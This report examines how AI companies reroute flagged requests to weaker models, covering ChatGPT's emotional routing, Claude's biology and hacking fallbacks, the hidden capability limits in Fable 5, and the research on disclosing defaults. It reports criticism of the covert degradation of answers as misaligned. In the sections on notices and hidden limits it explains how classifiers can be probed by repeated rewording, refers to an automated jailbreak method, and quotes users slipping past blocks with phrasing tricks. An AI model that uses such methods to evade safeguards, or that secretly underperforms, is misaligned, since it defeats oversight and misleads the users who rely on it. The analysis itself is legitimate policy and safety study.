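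Users can also face a lot of friction in getting from an answer to real help. In 2026 OpenAI introduced a feature that lets users name someone they trust, whom ChatGPT can contact in a crisis. *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature* (Chatterjee, 2026) reported that the feature was hard to find and that setting it up might be difficult for a person already in crisis. Even a model that responded perfectly to signs of suicidal thinking would have nobody to contact if the user had never found the setting.

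### A change of voice in a crisis

Switching models could also do harm. Because the router acts on single messages, the chatbot's manner changes just when the user reveals something painful. Someone who has talked to GPT-4o for an hour and then writes "I don't want to be here anymore" may get a reply in a different voice and take the change as a reaction to what they said. They might stop confiding in the chatbot or learn which words to avoid, and the classifier would then be less likely to detect their distress the next time.

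On Reddit, some users compared the newer models to a therapist trying too hard to keep an emotional distance. According to The Decoder, neurodivergent users and people under stress wrote that they had relied on ChatGPT to organize their thoughts and that the interruptions made it harder to use. These people chose to post in an angry discussion on a forum of keen users, so their comments show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

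Research on Replika, an AI companion app, has similar findings. Keeman and Keeman cite a Harvard Business School study in which users reported loss, betrayal and emotional harm after an update abruptly changed how their companions behaved. Another study they cite found grief-like reactions and less trust in the product. But Replika's users had lost a companion's familiar behavior altogether, while ChatGPT's router switched models for one reply and then switched back. That is a smaller loss, although repeated switching could make the chatbot seem unpredictable in a way that a single permanent change would not.

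Staying with a familiar model can also be dangerous. In the scripted conversation with the 17-year-old, GPT-4o would have seemed consistent to the user even while it missed the signs of self-harm. The nearly equal empathy scores suggest that a replacement model need not be colder, though an AI judge may overlook differences in style that matter a great deal to someone who has used one model every day.

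In the worked example, the router prevented 28 poor answers among the 135 people it correctly flagged. If the change of voice drove away 28 others in that group, about one in five of the 135, and being driven away did as much harm as a poor answer, the benefit would be gone. There is no evidence on whether the real share is near that level or lower. Researchers could adapt Keeman and Keeman's method to study part of the question. They could switch models halfway through a conversation, have clinicians rate the transcripts without knowing where the switch came, and ask volunteers who weren't in crisis how the change felt.

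OpenAI could make the switch less abrupt by keeping the replacement model for the rest of the conversation, so that the voice changes only once. But that would also prolong every false alarm, and at the error rates assumed here, there would be about seven false alarms for each real case. Improving the default model avoids the problem for the people who use it, because the same model can answer both the question about dessert and the message about not wanting to live.

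## How do labs steer risky requests to weaker models?

Anthropic and OpenAI send some questions about hacking or biology to weaker models because a very good answer can be dangerous, whereas the danger with messages about suicide is a bad answer. Many of the people affected mean no harm, because classifiers sort requests mostly by topic and can seldom identify who is asking.

### A fallback in Claude

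When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it gave a small group of security organizations Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. Much of the difference between the two is that Fable 5 falls back to a weaker model for risky requests. This lets Anthropic offer the public most of the model's abilities while withholding those it considers most dangerous.

Suppose a graduate student writing a thesis chapter with Claude Opus 5.5 asks for help redesigning a snake venom protein as a blood pressure drug. Scientists did similar work when they developed the drug captopril from venom components that make blood pressure crash, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). But molecular design is one of the topics Opus 5.5's biology classifiers screen for. The classifiers check the thesis file as well as the question, and can stop the request before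 the reply starts or partway through.

Claude then shows a notice, re-runs the request on Opus 5 and labels the reply as coming from that model. If the student next asks for help with the bibliography, Opus 5 answers that too, because the model picker doesn't switch back on its own.

The model that takes over depends on the topic and on the model the user picked:

| Flagged topic | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
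|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive hacking | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology that could serve medicine or weapons | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No switch |
| Some work on building advanced language models | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No switch |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | An Opus model | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

These switches are visible, though Fable 5 also had hidden limits on AI development work.

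Anthropic says Opus 5 can take over biology requests because it is less capable than Fable at the long research projects that could lead to significant risk. Opus 5 is better at hacking than its predecessor, so it has hacking classifiers and passes flagged requests to Opus 4.8. When Opus 5.5 improved at biology, Anthropic gave it biology classifiers similar to Fable's. If this pattern continues, users will often get an older model for the subjects where the new one has improved most. The older model has its own safeguards, so it can also refuse.

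The classifiers seem to work well against straightforward misuse. In Anthropic's tests, they kept Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks, although nobody was trying to evade them. Outsiders did try in a bug bounty that lasted more than 1,000 hours, and they found no universal jailbreak, which is a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests. Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress toward one in a short test, so a determined and well-funded attacker may be harder to stop.

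### The settings people start with

Automatic switching is on by default when someone first selects one of these models. If they turn it off, a flagged request pauses the conversation and the stronger model still doesn't answer it, so the default has little effect on safety. It mainly determines whether people immediately get an answer from the weaker model or first decide what to do.

Switching is probably the better default for most people, since Opus can answer many of the blocked questions. Turning it off makes more sense when the choice of model matters. Someone who leaves Claude Code working overnight could find that a weaker model wrote part of the program or, with switching off, that the job stopped partway through. The label on each reply helps with the first problem if the person checks it.

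Leaving the picker on the weaker model is harder to defend. Anthropic could have switched models for the flagged message only, as ChatGPT did with emotional messages, and returned the student to Opus 5.5 for the bibliography. It probably chose not to because the flagged request stays in the conversation, where the classifiers check it again. Anthropic warns that switching back may trigger another fallback. Staying on the weaker model spares users repeated notices, but research on defaults suggests that many won't switch back, so a false alarm could leave them with weaker answers for the rest of the conversation.

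Automatic switching to another model is off by default for developers who use Claude through the API, so they have to set up fallbacks themselves. Willison (2026), in *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5*, noted that the guardrails triggered often enough for the API to need new mechanisms to handle them. Without a fallback, a blocked request returns a status code of 200, which normally means success, along with a note that the model stopped. Software that checks only for errors might therefore show its users an empty reply. The default does let developers be sure that a model they didn't choose isn't answering their customers. But some developers will never change the setting, and their customers' blocked requests will go unanswered, a problem that users of Anthropic's own apps avoid.

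Anthropic also charges for requests blocked before the model has written anything, if the block comes from its classifiers for biology, language model development or distillation. It doesn't charge when its hacking classifiers block such a request. Anthropic says it charges because this disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards and because these three classifiers have its lowest false-positive rates. If the block comes partway through a reply, the user pays for the text processed up to that point. The user also pays for the weaker model's answer at that model's price, though Anthropic gives a credit for processing the conversation again.

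The charge adds friction, but it is cheap for an attacker who sends short messages. Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens, the small chunks of text that a model processes. Testing the classifier with 10,000 messages of 500 tokens each would cost about $50, while the same number of 20,000-token documents would cost $2,000. An honest researcher who sets off a false alarm with one such document would pay 20 cents, which might offend them but would not be a hardship. But a company that earns money from blocked requests has slightly less reason to reduce them. Limiting the charge to the most accurate classifiers is a sensible precaution, although Anthropic has not published the error rates that outsiders would need to check it.

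### How many biology questions are still blocked?

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and expected this to frustrate people with legitimate questions. It said the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier, which would also have kept Fable from programmers and accountants who never ask about biology.

Anthropic divides biology requests into four groups: clearly harmful, dual-use (they could help make a medicine or a weapon), very likely harmless, and clearly harmless. The classifier blocks the first two groups. It also blocks requests in the third, which Anthropic calls a safety margin, because people who want to build a weapon can make their requests look like ordinary research. At launch, the margin was so wide that the classifier blocked questions from people who wanted to understand their symptoms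 or lab results.

In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the margin. It rewrote the classifier's training rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. In its own testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

The 85% cut is a big improvement, but Anthropic had deliberately started with very strict blocking. If "almost all" meant 95 of every 100 biology questions, about 14 would still be blocked after the cut. The true figure depends on what people ask, and Anthropic hasn't published it.

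The company has also described the 85% reduction in two ways. The August announcement applied it to all biology fallbacks, while Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Suppose there were 1,000 fallbacks before the change, 900 on harmless elementary questions and 100 on professional research. Then 150 would remain under the first description and 235 under the second (135 elementary requests plus all 100 professional ones). Neither description includes the number of dangerous requests that the new classifier misses. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but "generally" could mean 99% of the time or 80%.

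Professional researchers gained much less. In late August, Anthropic told biologists and chemists that they were still limited to Opus models. Anthropic also counts a flag as a false positive only if the request falls outside the topics the classifier is supposed to block, which include dual-use research. The student's snake venom project would therefore count as a correct detection, even though the student only wants to make a medicine. A classifier can have a very low false-positive rate by this definition and still block many honest biologists.

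Anthropic's launch figure, that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, has the same problem because it is an average over all users. A novelist might never see a fallback, while a virologist who used Fable 5 in its first weeks could expect one in nearly every working session.

One of Anthropic's comparisons gives a rough idea of how much the safeguards reduce quality. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Anthropic reported scores of 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1, with weaker models handling the tasks that Fable's classifiers flagged. Some of the five-point gap may be chance, and ordinary programming is probably flagged less often than the test tasks. The loss could be much larger for people whose work is flagged.

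Anthropic also reported that the hacking classifiers intervened about 60% less often per Claude Code session with Fable 5.1. Part of that drop came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, but not write attacks that use them. The classifiers may also have become more accurate, but the 60% figure does not separate the two causes.

*Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, published by Anthropic that September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Such requests are so rare that, as with distress in ChatGPT, most flagged messages are probably harmless. Anthropic accepts these false alarms because a weaker answer does most users little harm, while a single biological attack could kill a great many people. The argument for rerouting is strongest when the weaker model can still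 do the user's job, and weakest when researchers need the stronger model to find a treatment.

### OpenAI's switch to GPT-5.2

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026, its safeguards also included "routing some high-risk traffic to a less capable model" (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" hacking ability, which includes automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI said it had no definitive proof that the model had this ability but could not rule it out.

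On February 12, a subscriber noticed that GPT-5.3-Codex had suddenly become much slower and felt very different. The subscriber turned on detailed logs, which listed GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered, and asked on the forum Hacker News whether others had seen the same (*GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*). A bug had apparently caused OpenAI's system to flag some users who had done nothing suspicious. After the fix, the subscriber reported another switch, despite having verified their identity with OpenAI.

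OpenAI had disclosed the policy a week earlier, but only in a long technical document. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) warned that legitimate security work "may be impacted" while the company adjusted its classifiers. That warning wouldn't have helped programmers who weren't doing security work and had no reason to suspect a switch. Without a notice, they might blame their own instructions or conclude that the new model was bad.

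By April, Codex displayed a message about the change of model and a banner warning of "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk", according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a guide for programmers. The guide also cites dozens of complaints about false alarms, including one from a user who was only tidying up a program's interface. Repeated flags could lead OpenAI to send all of an account's requests to the weaker model until the user verified their identity or the restriction expired. A few false alarms could therefore affect everything a programmer did with Codex, whereas a false alarm in Claude affects one conversation.

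It is also uncertain how much the switch improved safety, because a fallback protects people only if the second model is clearly worse at the dangerous task, and the evidence for GPT-5.2 was mixed. OpenAI tested its models on simulated attacks against computer networks and counted an attack as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 tries. Of the eleven scenarios for which the system card gives results for both models, GPT-5.3-Codex solved ten and GPT-5.2 Thinking solved seven. But in network attack challenges run by the security company Irregular, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 86% of the time and GPT-5.2 Thinking 100%. The older model also did better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, by 80% to 72%. Irregular ran the two models with different supporting software, which may account for some of the difference in its results.

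According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may now respond to suspicious API activity by temporarily cutting off access to its most capable hacking models, so that requests return an error. The restriction can last seven days, though customers can appeal. If a company's software doesn't give each user a separate identifier, one person's activity can cause the whole company to lose access. An error is more disruptive than a fallback to a weaker model, but customers can't mistake it for a poor answer from the model they chose.

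### Proving who you are

OpenAI says it wants to know more about the person asking because a request like "Find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a programmer doing ordinary work or from a thief who has stolen the code. Both companies run verification programs that let approved users do more security work on the stronger models.

OpenAI and Anthropic start from different defaults. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI gave logged-in users the advanced abilities from the start and required only those who often used the riskiest ones to verify their identity. Most people would never have to do this, but an attacker might get some help before the system detected a pattern. Anthropic's publicly available models block most security work beyond routine tasks, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and professionals have to apply before they can do more. That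 stops more attackers at the first attempt, but it requires far more honest people to apply.

Since October 2026, Anthropic's program has had three levels. The details below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analyzing malware, responding to attacks | Breaking into systems with the owner's permission | Testing power grids or flight systems |
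| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| Plans | Any paid plan or the API | Enterprise or API | Enterprise or API |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

The verification program requires a government photo ID from individuals and may also require a live selfie. People may first hear of the program when Claude blocks them. AppSec Santa (2026) describes Claude refusing to discuss a worm (self-spreading malware) that targeted Claude Code. The refusal message linked to the verification program.

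The program offers less to freelancers hired to break into companies' systems. Individuals can get only Defense Access, which doesn't include that work, and anyone who serves clients needs a separate approval. A small testing firm without well-known credentials can apply for Red Team Access, but it must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and show proof of recent work. Students on the free plan can't apply. Approved users on the $20 Pro plan have to buy extra credits to use Mythos.

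An organization's country and customers can also affect its access. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that the company considers local law and the risk that someone could force an organization to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. It reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government, and only a set of US organizations could use Mythos 5.1 at release. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that such programs give AI companies a say in which defenders get the best tools. A hospital in a country that Anthropic considers risky may have to defend itself against the same attackers as an American hospital, but with a weaker model.

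Security verification doesn't change the biology safeguards, so the student with the snake venom project would need a different program. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research, but it verifies organizations, so the student would need their university or laboratory to join.

Anthropic tells even verified security users to still expect some blocks on work that their level allows. An identity check also doesn't show what someone intends to do. The people in Anthropic's five biology cases were scientists, and a credential check might have let them through. Anthropic therefore normally requires members of the security program to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and it can withdraw their access later.

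## Does steering still work when users are told?

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it included a safeguard that secretly made answers less useful when users asked for help with "frontier LLM development", meaning building the most advanced language models. The next day, after an outcry from AI researchers, the company apologized and promised to replace the hidden limit with a visible fallback.

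Anthropic had judged that this safeguard would work better in secret. Experiments suggest that most defaults still work when people are told about them, although people often assume that defaults work only because nobody notices them. However, nobody in those experiments was trying to defeat the default.

### Fable 5's hidden limits

On June 11, Anthropic revised the passage that caused the outcry, according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026), a document on the model's abilities and risks. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) preserves the original wording. The limits covered requests such as designing AI chips or building software for pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. Anthropic would apply the limits through methods such as altering the prompt, adding a "steering vector" (numbers that push the model's internal activity in a chosen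 direction), or using a small amount of extra training that made the model worse at these tasks. Fable would not pass the requests to another model.

Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations, so the effect on those few customers could be large. If they sent 0.1% of all requests, Anthropic would have weakened roughly 30% of the answers they got. If they were heavy users who sent 1% of requests, the share would be about 3%. Nobody outside Anthropic could tell which organizations these were.

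The company disclosed the policy on page 13 of a 319-page document. But its launch announcement listed only three subjects that would trigger a safeguard (hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation), and in it the company promised to tell users whenever Fable fell back to another model. The promise was accurate because the hidden limits involved no fallback, but anyone who read only the announcement could reasonably have concluded that Fable had no hidden limits.

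Reading page 13 would not have helped much either. Suppose a programmer asks Fable to speed up some training software and gets code that runs slowly. The programmer can learn from the system card that Anthropic weakens some answers, but not whether it weakened this one. They might spend a week looking for a fault in the rest of the software, or assume Anthropic weakened the answer when the model had made an ordinary mistake.

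### Why Anthropic chose secrecy

Anthropic gave several reasons for having a limit. It worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but it most wanted to stop the companies that were most willing to break that rule. After the outcry, it also cited national security. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a spokesperson gave the example of foreign adversaries using Claude to get more out of their own chips.

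In a statement that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic explained why it had kept the limit secret. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can have a narrower target, which let the company release the model quickly "with very few false positives". Anthropic now called this "the wrong tradeoff" and said users should know which safeguards exist and why. It also warned that the visible version would flag more harmless requests until the classifiers improved.

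Telling users when a classifier flags their requests does make the classifier easier to probe. Suppose one rewording in 200 gets a forbidden request past it. If Claude shows a notice whenever the classifier flags a request, an attacker's program can keep rewording the request until no notice appears, which would take about 200 cheap attempts on average. Without a notice, the attacker has to judge whether each answer is as good as Fable can manage. If the request is for training software, that might mean running the code on expensive machines. Britain's AI Security Institute has published an automated attack, boundary-point jailbreaking, that keeps adjusting prompts according to whether the classifier flags them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes it as able to find universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers.

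It is uncertain how long secrecy would have held off a well-funded rival. One reader of that essay predicted that Chinese developers would learn to recognize the weakened answers within hours. Another doubted it, because a developer who has never seen Fable's best work on a problem has nothing to compare an answer with. A rival could at least have given the same tasks to Opus 4.8 and looked for cases where Fable, supposedly the stronger model, did no better.

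*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* also asks why, if secrecy made safeguards more robust, Anthropic didn't use it for hacking, where more seems to be at stake. Anthropic's statement suggests that it used secrecy mainly to save time. The hacking safeguards were visible from the start and held up well in the bug bounty. Visible safeguards can therefore be strong, but Anthropic made these strong partly by making them broad. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" was routed to a weaker model the day after launch, though Fable answered it normally a day later.

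Weakening a model while it runs can also cause technical problems. Anthropic reported that early prototypes of the hidden limits caused repeated reasoning failures, along with what it called apparent distress in the model. It said the released version did not increase that distress. With a fallback, the user gets an answer from an ordinary model that Anthropic has already tested.

### Secrecy and restriction

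The critics had two complaints, one about the secrecy and one about the restriction itself. Making the limit visible answered only the first.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, accepted that Anthropic had the right to openly filter questions on hacking and biology. But in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert called a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me" misaligned, meaning it does not serve the person using it. Lambert also asked why AI research didn't get a classifier and a notice like the other subjects, and took the difference as a sign that Anthropic was protecting its market position. When Anthropic adopted a classifier and a notice for AI research, Lambert welcomed the change but wrote that it did not fully restore trust.

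Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, was concerned that the "secret sabotage" policy hurt the cause of AI safety by lending weight to the claim that it is hype labs use to justify monopolies (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The next time a lab restricts a model because of a real danger, people who remember Fable's hidden limits may doubt the lab's reasons.

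Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, objected mainly to the restriction. He argued that Anthropic kept its best model for its own research while limiting everyone else's, so it could pull further ahead and gain more power. He proposed that the lab with the top model should not use it for frontier research, while everyone else should have access. He said the frontier would then stand still by definition, but a rival with access to the top model could use it to build a better one. His objection about power still applies to the visible version of the restriction, which covers the same kind of work. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the notice and said it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely. Anthropic kept these refusals and later applied them to Opus 5.5 as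 well.

Secrecy also harmed people whom the limits never touched. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that its writer asked many friends in safety research whether their work would trigger the limits. Almost none of them could tell, and they hesitated to use Fable at all. Mowshowitz, who thought some of the anger excessive, considered this the decisive objection. Out of 100,000 requests, the hidden limits would weaken about 30. A visible safeguard, if it had to be ten times as broad, would send 300 to Opus 4.8. But if secrecy made people suspicious of the answers to even 3% of requests, that would affect 3,000. The 3% is a guess, but the argument holds for much lower figures, since a user who gets a notice and a good answer from Opus is not much worse off.

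### Experiments on disclosed defaults

Anthropic kept Fable's limits secret because it expected people to work around them. An ordinary default doesn't have that problem, but if it works by going unnoticed, telling people about it could remove its effect.

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues tested this in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015). They asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that records which treatments a person would want if they became too ill to say. The form was preset to favor comfort for some people and prolonging life for others. The researchers told some participants about the default beforehand. They told the others afterward and let them revise their answers. The defaults still influenced choices in both groups.

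Steffel, Williams and Pogacar reported a series of experiments on consumer choices in *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (2016). People considered a default fairer when the company disclosed its purpose, but disclosure did not make the default less influential. Asking people to spell out their preferences before they chose did weaken the default's influence. People who know that a default may influence them still don't know what they would have chosen without it, so the influence is hard to correct for.

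In both studies, many of the choices cost participants nothing, but Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues used real money in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018). Laboratory participants could give part of their payment to climate protection, and they gave more when an amount was preset. The researchers told one group that the preset amount might influence them, another its purpose, and a third both. None of these disclosures significantly reduced the effect.

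Paunov, Wänke and Vogel found in *Transparency Effects on Policy Compliance* (2019) that explaining how a default works made people more likely to go along with it. They suggest that people resist a default less when whoever set it is open about it.

On this evidence, most, and perhaps all, of a default's effect remains when users are told about it. But experiments of this size can easily miss a moderate loss. Suppose disclosure reduces the increase in uptake from 20 percentage points to 12, a 40% loss. An experiment with 100 people in each group would fail to detect that difference about four times in five.

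Chrome's redesigned security warning is some evidence from a real product that open steering can work. Most people who saw the warning did not continue to the site, although Google never compared it with one that hid the steering.

### What carries over to a model picker

These results apply best to the model that a new account starts on. A company could write next to the model's name, "We start you on this model because it is less likely to flatter you. You can change it here." The experiments suggest that most people would keep the default, and those who switched would know they were giving up a model less likely to flatter them. The note would probably weaken the default only slightly and make it seem fairer.

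The effect of telling users may depend on the stated purpose. Many participants would have supported protecting the climate anyway, but users told "We start you on this model because it costs us less" might switch to another model. Earlier research found that defaults have less influence on people who distrust whoever set them. If an honest explanation would lead many users to switch, that is a reason to reconsider the default, because it worked by keeping them uninformed.

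The experiments also lasted minutes, while people use chatbots for months. Someone who accepts a disclosed default at first may change it days later after a dull answer. Nobody appears to have published a test of disclosure in a model picker, though a company could run one on its new users.

A larger difference is that participants in the experiments could always see which option they were getting, and researchers hid or revealed only the default's influence. With Fable's limits, Anthropic hid what the user was getting. A study in which people accept a preset donation after learning that it may sway them is not evidence that they would accept a weakened answer that looks like a full one. It does undercut the excuse that steering must be secret to work.

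### People who want to beat the safeguard

Someone filling in a medical directive has no reason to work around the default, because they can reject it by ticking a different box. Someone who wants Fable to write attack software can't opt out that way, so a notice is mainly useful to them as a clue about which wording to try next.

Messages about distress fall somewhere in between. Most people who write to ChatGPT about a breakup aren't trying to avoid being routed to another model, but someone who wants to keep talking to GPT-4o may learn from a notice which words to avoid. Avoiding the switch mainly endangers the user rather than other people.

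A company that tells users about a misuse safeguard can therefore either keep the classifier narrow and accept that more people will get around it, or make it broader and flag more harmless requests. Anthropic chose to make it broader. A better classifier would reduce both problems, but it takes time to build, and hiding the safeguard lets a company release the model sooner.

A company comparing these choices should consider how much harm each false positive does as well as how many there are. After Anthropic made the limits visible, one reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reported a fallback while checking doubtful mathematics in a published machine learning paper. The answer was good enough that, without the notice, the reader would not have known Opus wrote it. A visible false positive like this does little damage, but a hidden one could leave a subtle weakness in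 code that the user later relies on.

Users can also report false positives they can see. Anthropic asked them to do so through a feedback command, a thumbs-down button or an appeal form, and said the reports would help it tune the classifiers. If the limits had been hidden, Anthropic would have lost most of those reports. It could also have widened the limits over time, and outsiders would have noticed only that Fable seemed to be getting worse.

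Researchers who test models also need to know when steering happens. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on the programming test Terminal-Bench 2.1, 20.9% of the attempts triggered a fallback to Opus 4.8. Fable scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5. Because the fallbacks were visible, the company could count them and readers could interpret the score. An outside researcher testing Fable on AI development under the hidden limits would have measured a deliberately weakened model and might have reported the result as Fable's true ability.

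Honest users also learn to work around visible safeguards. Mowshowitz quotes a researcher who wrote that Fable would help study the inside of AI models "as long as i say for safety reasons every six words" and avoid the word "improve". The researcher was probably half joking. But if such tricks work, legitimate users can get around false positives, and the safeguard becomes less effective against everyone else.

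### Five levels of notice

Companies can tell users about an intervention in at least five ways, all of which ChatGPT or Claude has used.

| Level of notice | Example | What an honest user can do | What an evader learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policy page | Fable 5's original hidden limits | Decide whether to use the product | That a safeguard exists |
| An answer when asked | ChatGPT's emotional routing in September 2025 | Check, if they suspect a switch | Which messages trigger it, by asking every time |
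| A label afterward | "Retried with 5.1 thinking mini" in ChatGPT | Treat the answer with more caution or run it again | Which messages trigger it |
| A notice at the time | Claude's automatic fallback | Take the change into account and report a mistake | Which messages trigger it |
| A notice with a choice | Claude with automatic switching turned off | Edit the message or accept a weaker model | Which messages trigger it, before any answer |

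Disclosing a model switch only when users ask is a poor compromise for a misuse safeguard. If the answers are truthful, an attacker's program can easily ask after every message and learn nearly as much as it would from an automatic notice. The company gives up much of the protection of secrecy, and most of the people it has switched still don't know.

A label after the answer has a similar weakness if it is easy to miss. Someone who copies a reply into a report may never see small text below the reply. A notice at the time of the switch is more useful because it appears before the person relies on the answer, and an attacker learns little more from it than from a label.

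A company has more room to compromise over what the notice contains. It can tell the user that a switch happened, which broad subject caused it, or which words did. The subject is of little use to attackers, who know what they asked for, but it can help an honest user whose attached file set off the classifier. The exact words would help both attackers and honest users. When an Anthropic classifier blocks a request through the API, the response gives only the subject category.

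A company could also delay the notice, for example by sending users a weekly list of their flagged requests. This would slow down attackers, who could test only one round of rewordings a week. But a student might hand in a thesis chapter before learning that a weaker model had written part of the analysis. Delay might suit accounts that have already triggered many flags, because those flags are more likely to come from probing than from bad luck.

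Giving users a choice makes most sense when the safeguard protects them. For example, if a message about a breakup triggers a switch to another model, the user could get a button to return to the one they picked. The disclosure experiments suggest that many would not press it. The same button would let people bypass a safeguard against misuse, so Claude doesn't offer one for blocked requests.

Even a good notice could harm a user in crisis. A person who has just written about wanting to die might take "We have moved you to a safer model" as a rejection, and might be in no state to choose between models. A short label under the reply that opens to an explanation would still be honest and would interrupt less.

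## Why do people resist losing the model they prefer?

People may object to a model change even when the company announces it in advance. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, and protest posts peaked around that date. Some protesters had lost a tool they worked with, some had lost what felt like a friend, and some were angry mainly because OpenAI had taken away a choice.

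### Removed, restored, retired

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on August 7, 2025. Subscribers protested, and OpenAI restored the model for them within days, but not for free users. OpenAI later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth.

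OpenAI also had reasons to want people to stop using GPT-4o. In April 2025, it withdrew an update within days because the update had made the model too flattering. In August, it listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. In November, a member of its technical staff wrote "I hope it dies soon" about GPT-4o on X, calling the model "insufficiently aligned".

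In its January 2026 retirement notice, OpenAI cited GPT-4o's 0.1% daily usage and the improvements in newer models, and said that retiring it would let the company focus on the models most people use. OpenAI did not mention flattery or reliance, so the retirement would have looked routine to someone who read only the notice.

GPT-4o remained available to developers through the API, but four days after the retirement, OpenAI removed the alias "chatgpt-4o-latest", which had given them the version used in ChatGPT. As of August 2026, the newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024. A user who moved to another company's app to keep GPT-4o might therefore have found that it behaved differently.

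### What the protesters wrote

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written between August 6 and 14, 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% showed practical dependence on it, and 6% did both. These figures may overstate practical dependence, since only 55 posts (3.7%) were about productivity or automating tasks. Most of the other posts counted as practical seem to come from a category for feeling respected and understood, which is close to attachment.

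Wu covered a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to assign a main theme to each of the 57,419 posts that made sense on their own.

| Main theme | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's response and whether to trust it | 15.3% |
| Experiences with GPT-4o | 14.9% |
| Organizing the protest | 10.9% |
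| User rights and AI governance | 9.7% |
| What made GPT-4o special | 9.5% |
| Routing, safety mechanisms and other changes to how the model behaved | 7.9% |
| How OpenAI handled the transition | 6.7% |
| Alternatives to GPT-4o | 2.3% |
| No clear theme | 22.8% |

The 7.9% probably understates how many posts objected to safety routing and similar changes, because each post could have only one theme. When Wu looked at what people demanded, about 10% of posts called on OpenAI to stop or undo such changes.

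About 40% of the posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's style and the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights, 28% the lack of an equal replacement, and 25% wider public values. Only 11% cited personalized help or a shared working history. The percentages add up to more than 100 because Wu counted up to two reasons per post.

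Many people posting under #keep4o wrote that no other model could replace GPT-4o, but very few posts were mainly about finding an alternative. Wu takes this to mean that the protesters doubted whether GPT-4o could be replaced at all. Another explanation is that people who found an alternative stopped posting under the hashtag. Lai suggests that many users thought of their companion as inseparable from the model. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui", and a person who believes that would not see any other model as a replacement.

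Wu's percentages are provisional. So far, Wu has checked only the sorting of reasons, by having one person read 200 posts. On the main reasons, that reader agreed moderately to well with the majority of five AI models. Wu has not checked the themes and demands this way.

Neither study can show how ChatGPT users in general felt. People who preferred GPT-5, or who never noticed the change, had no reason to post under a hashtag that means "keep GPT-4o". A few accounts also wrote many of the posts in Lai's sample. The ten most active of the 381 accounts wrote 28% of the posts, and one account wrote 79.

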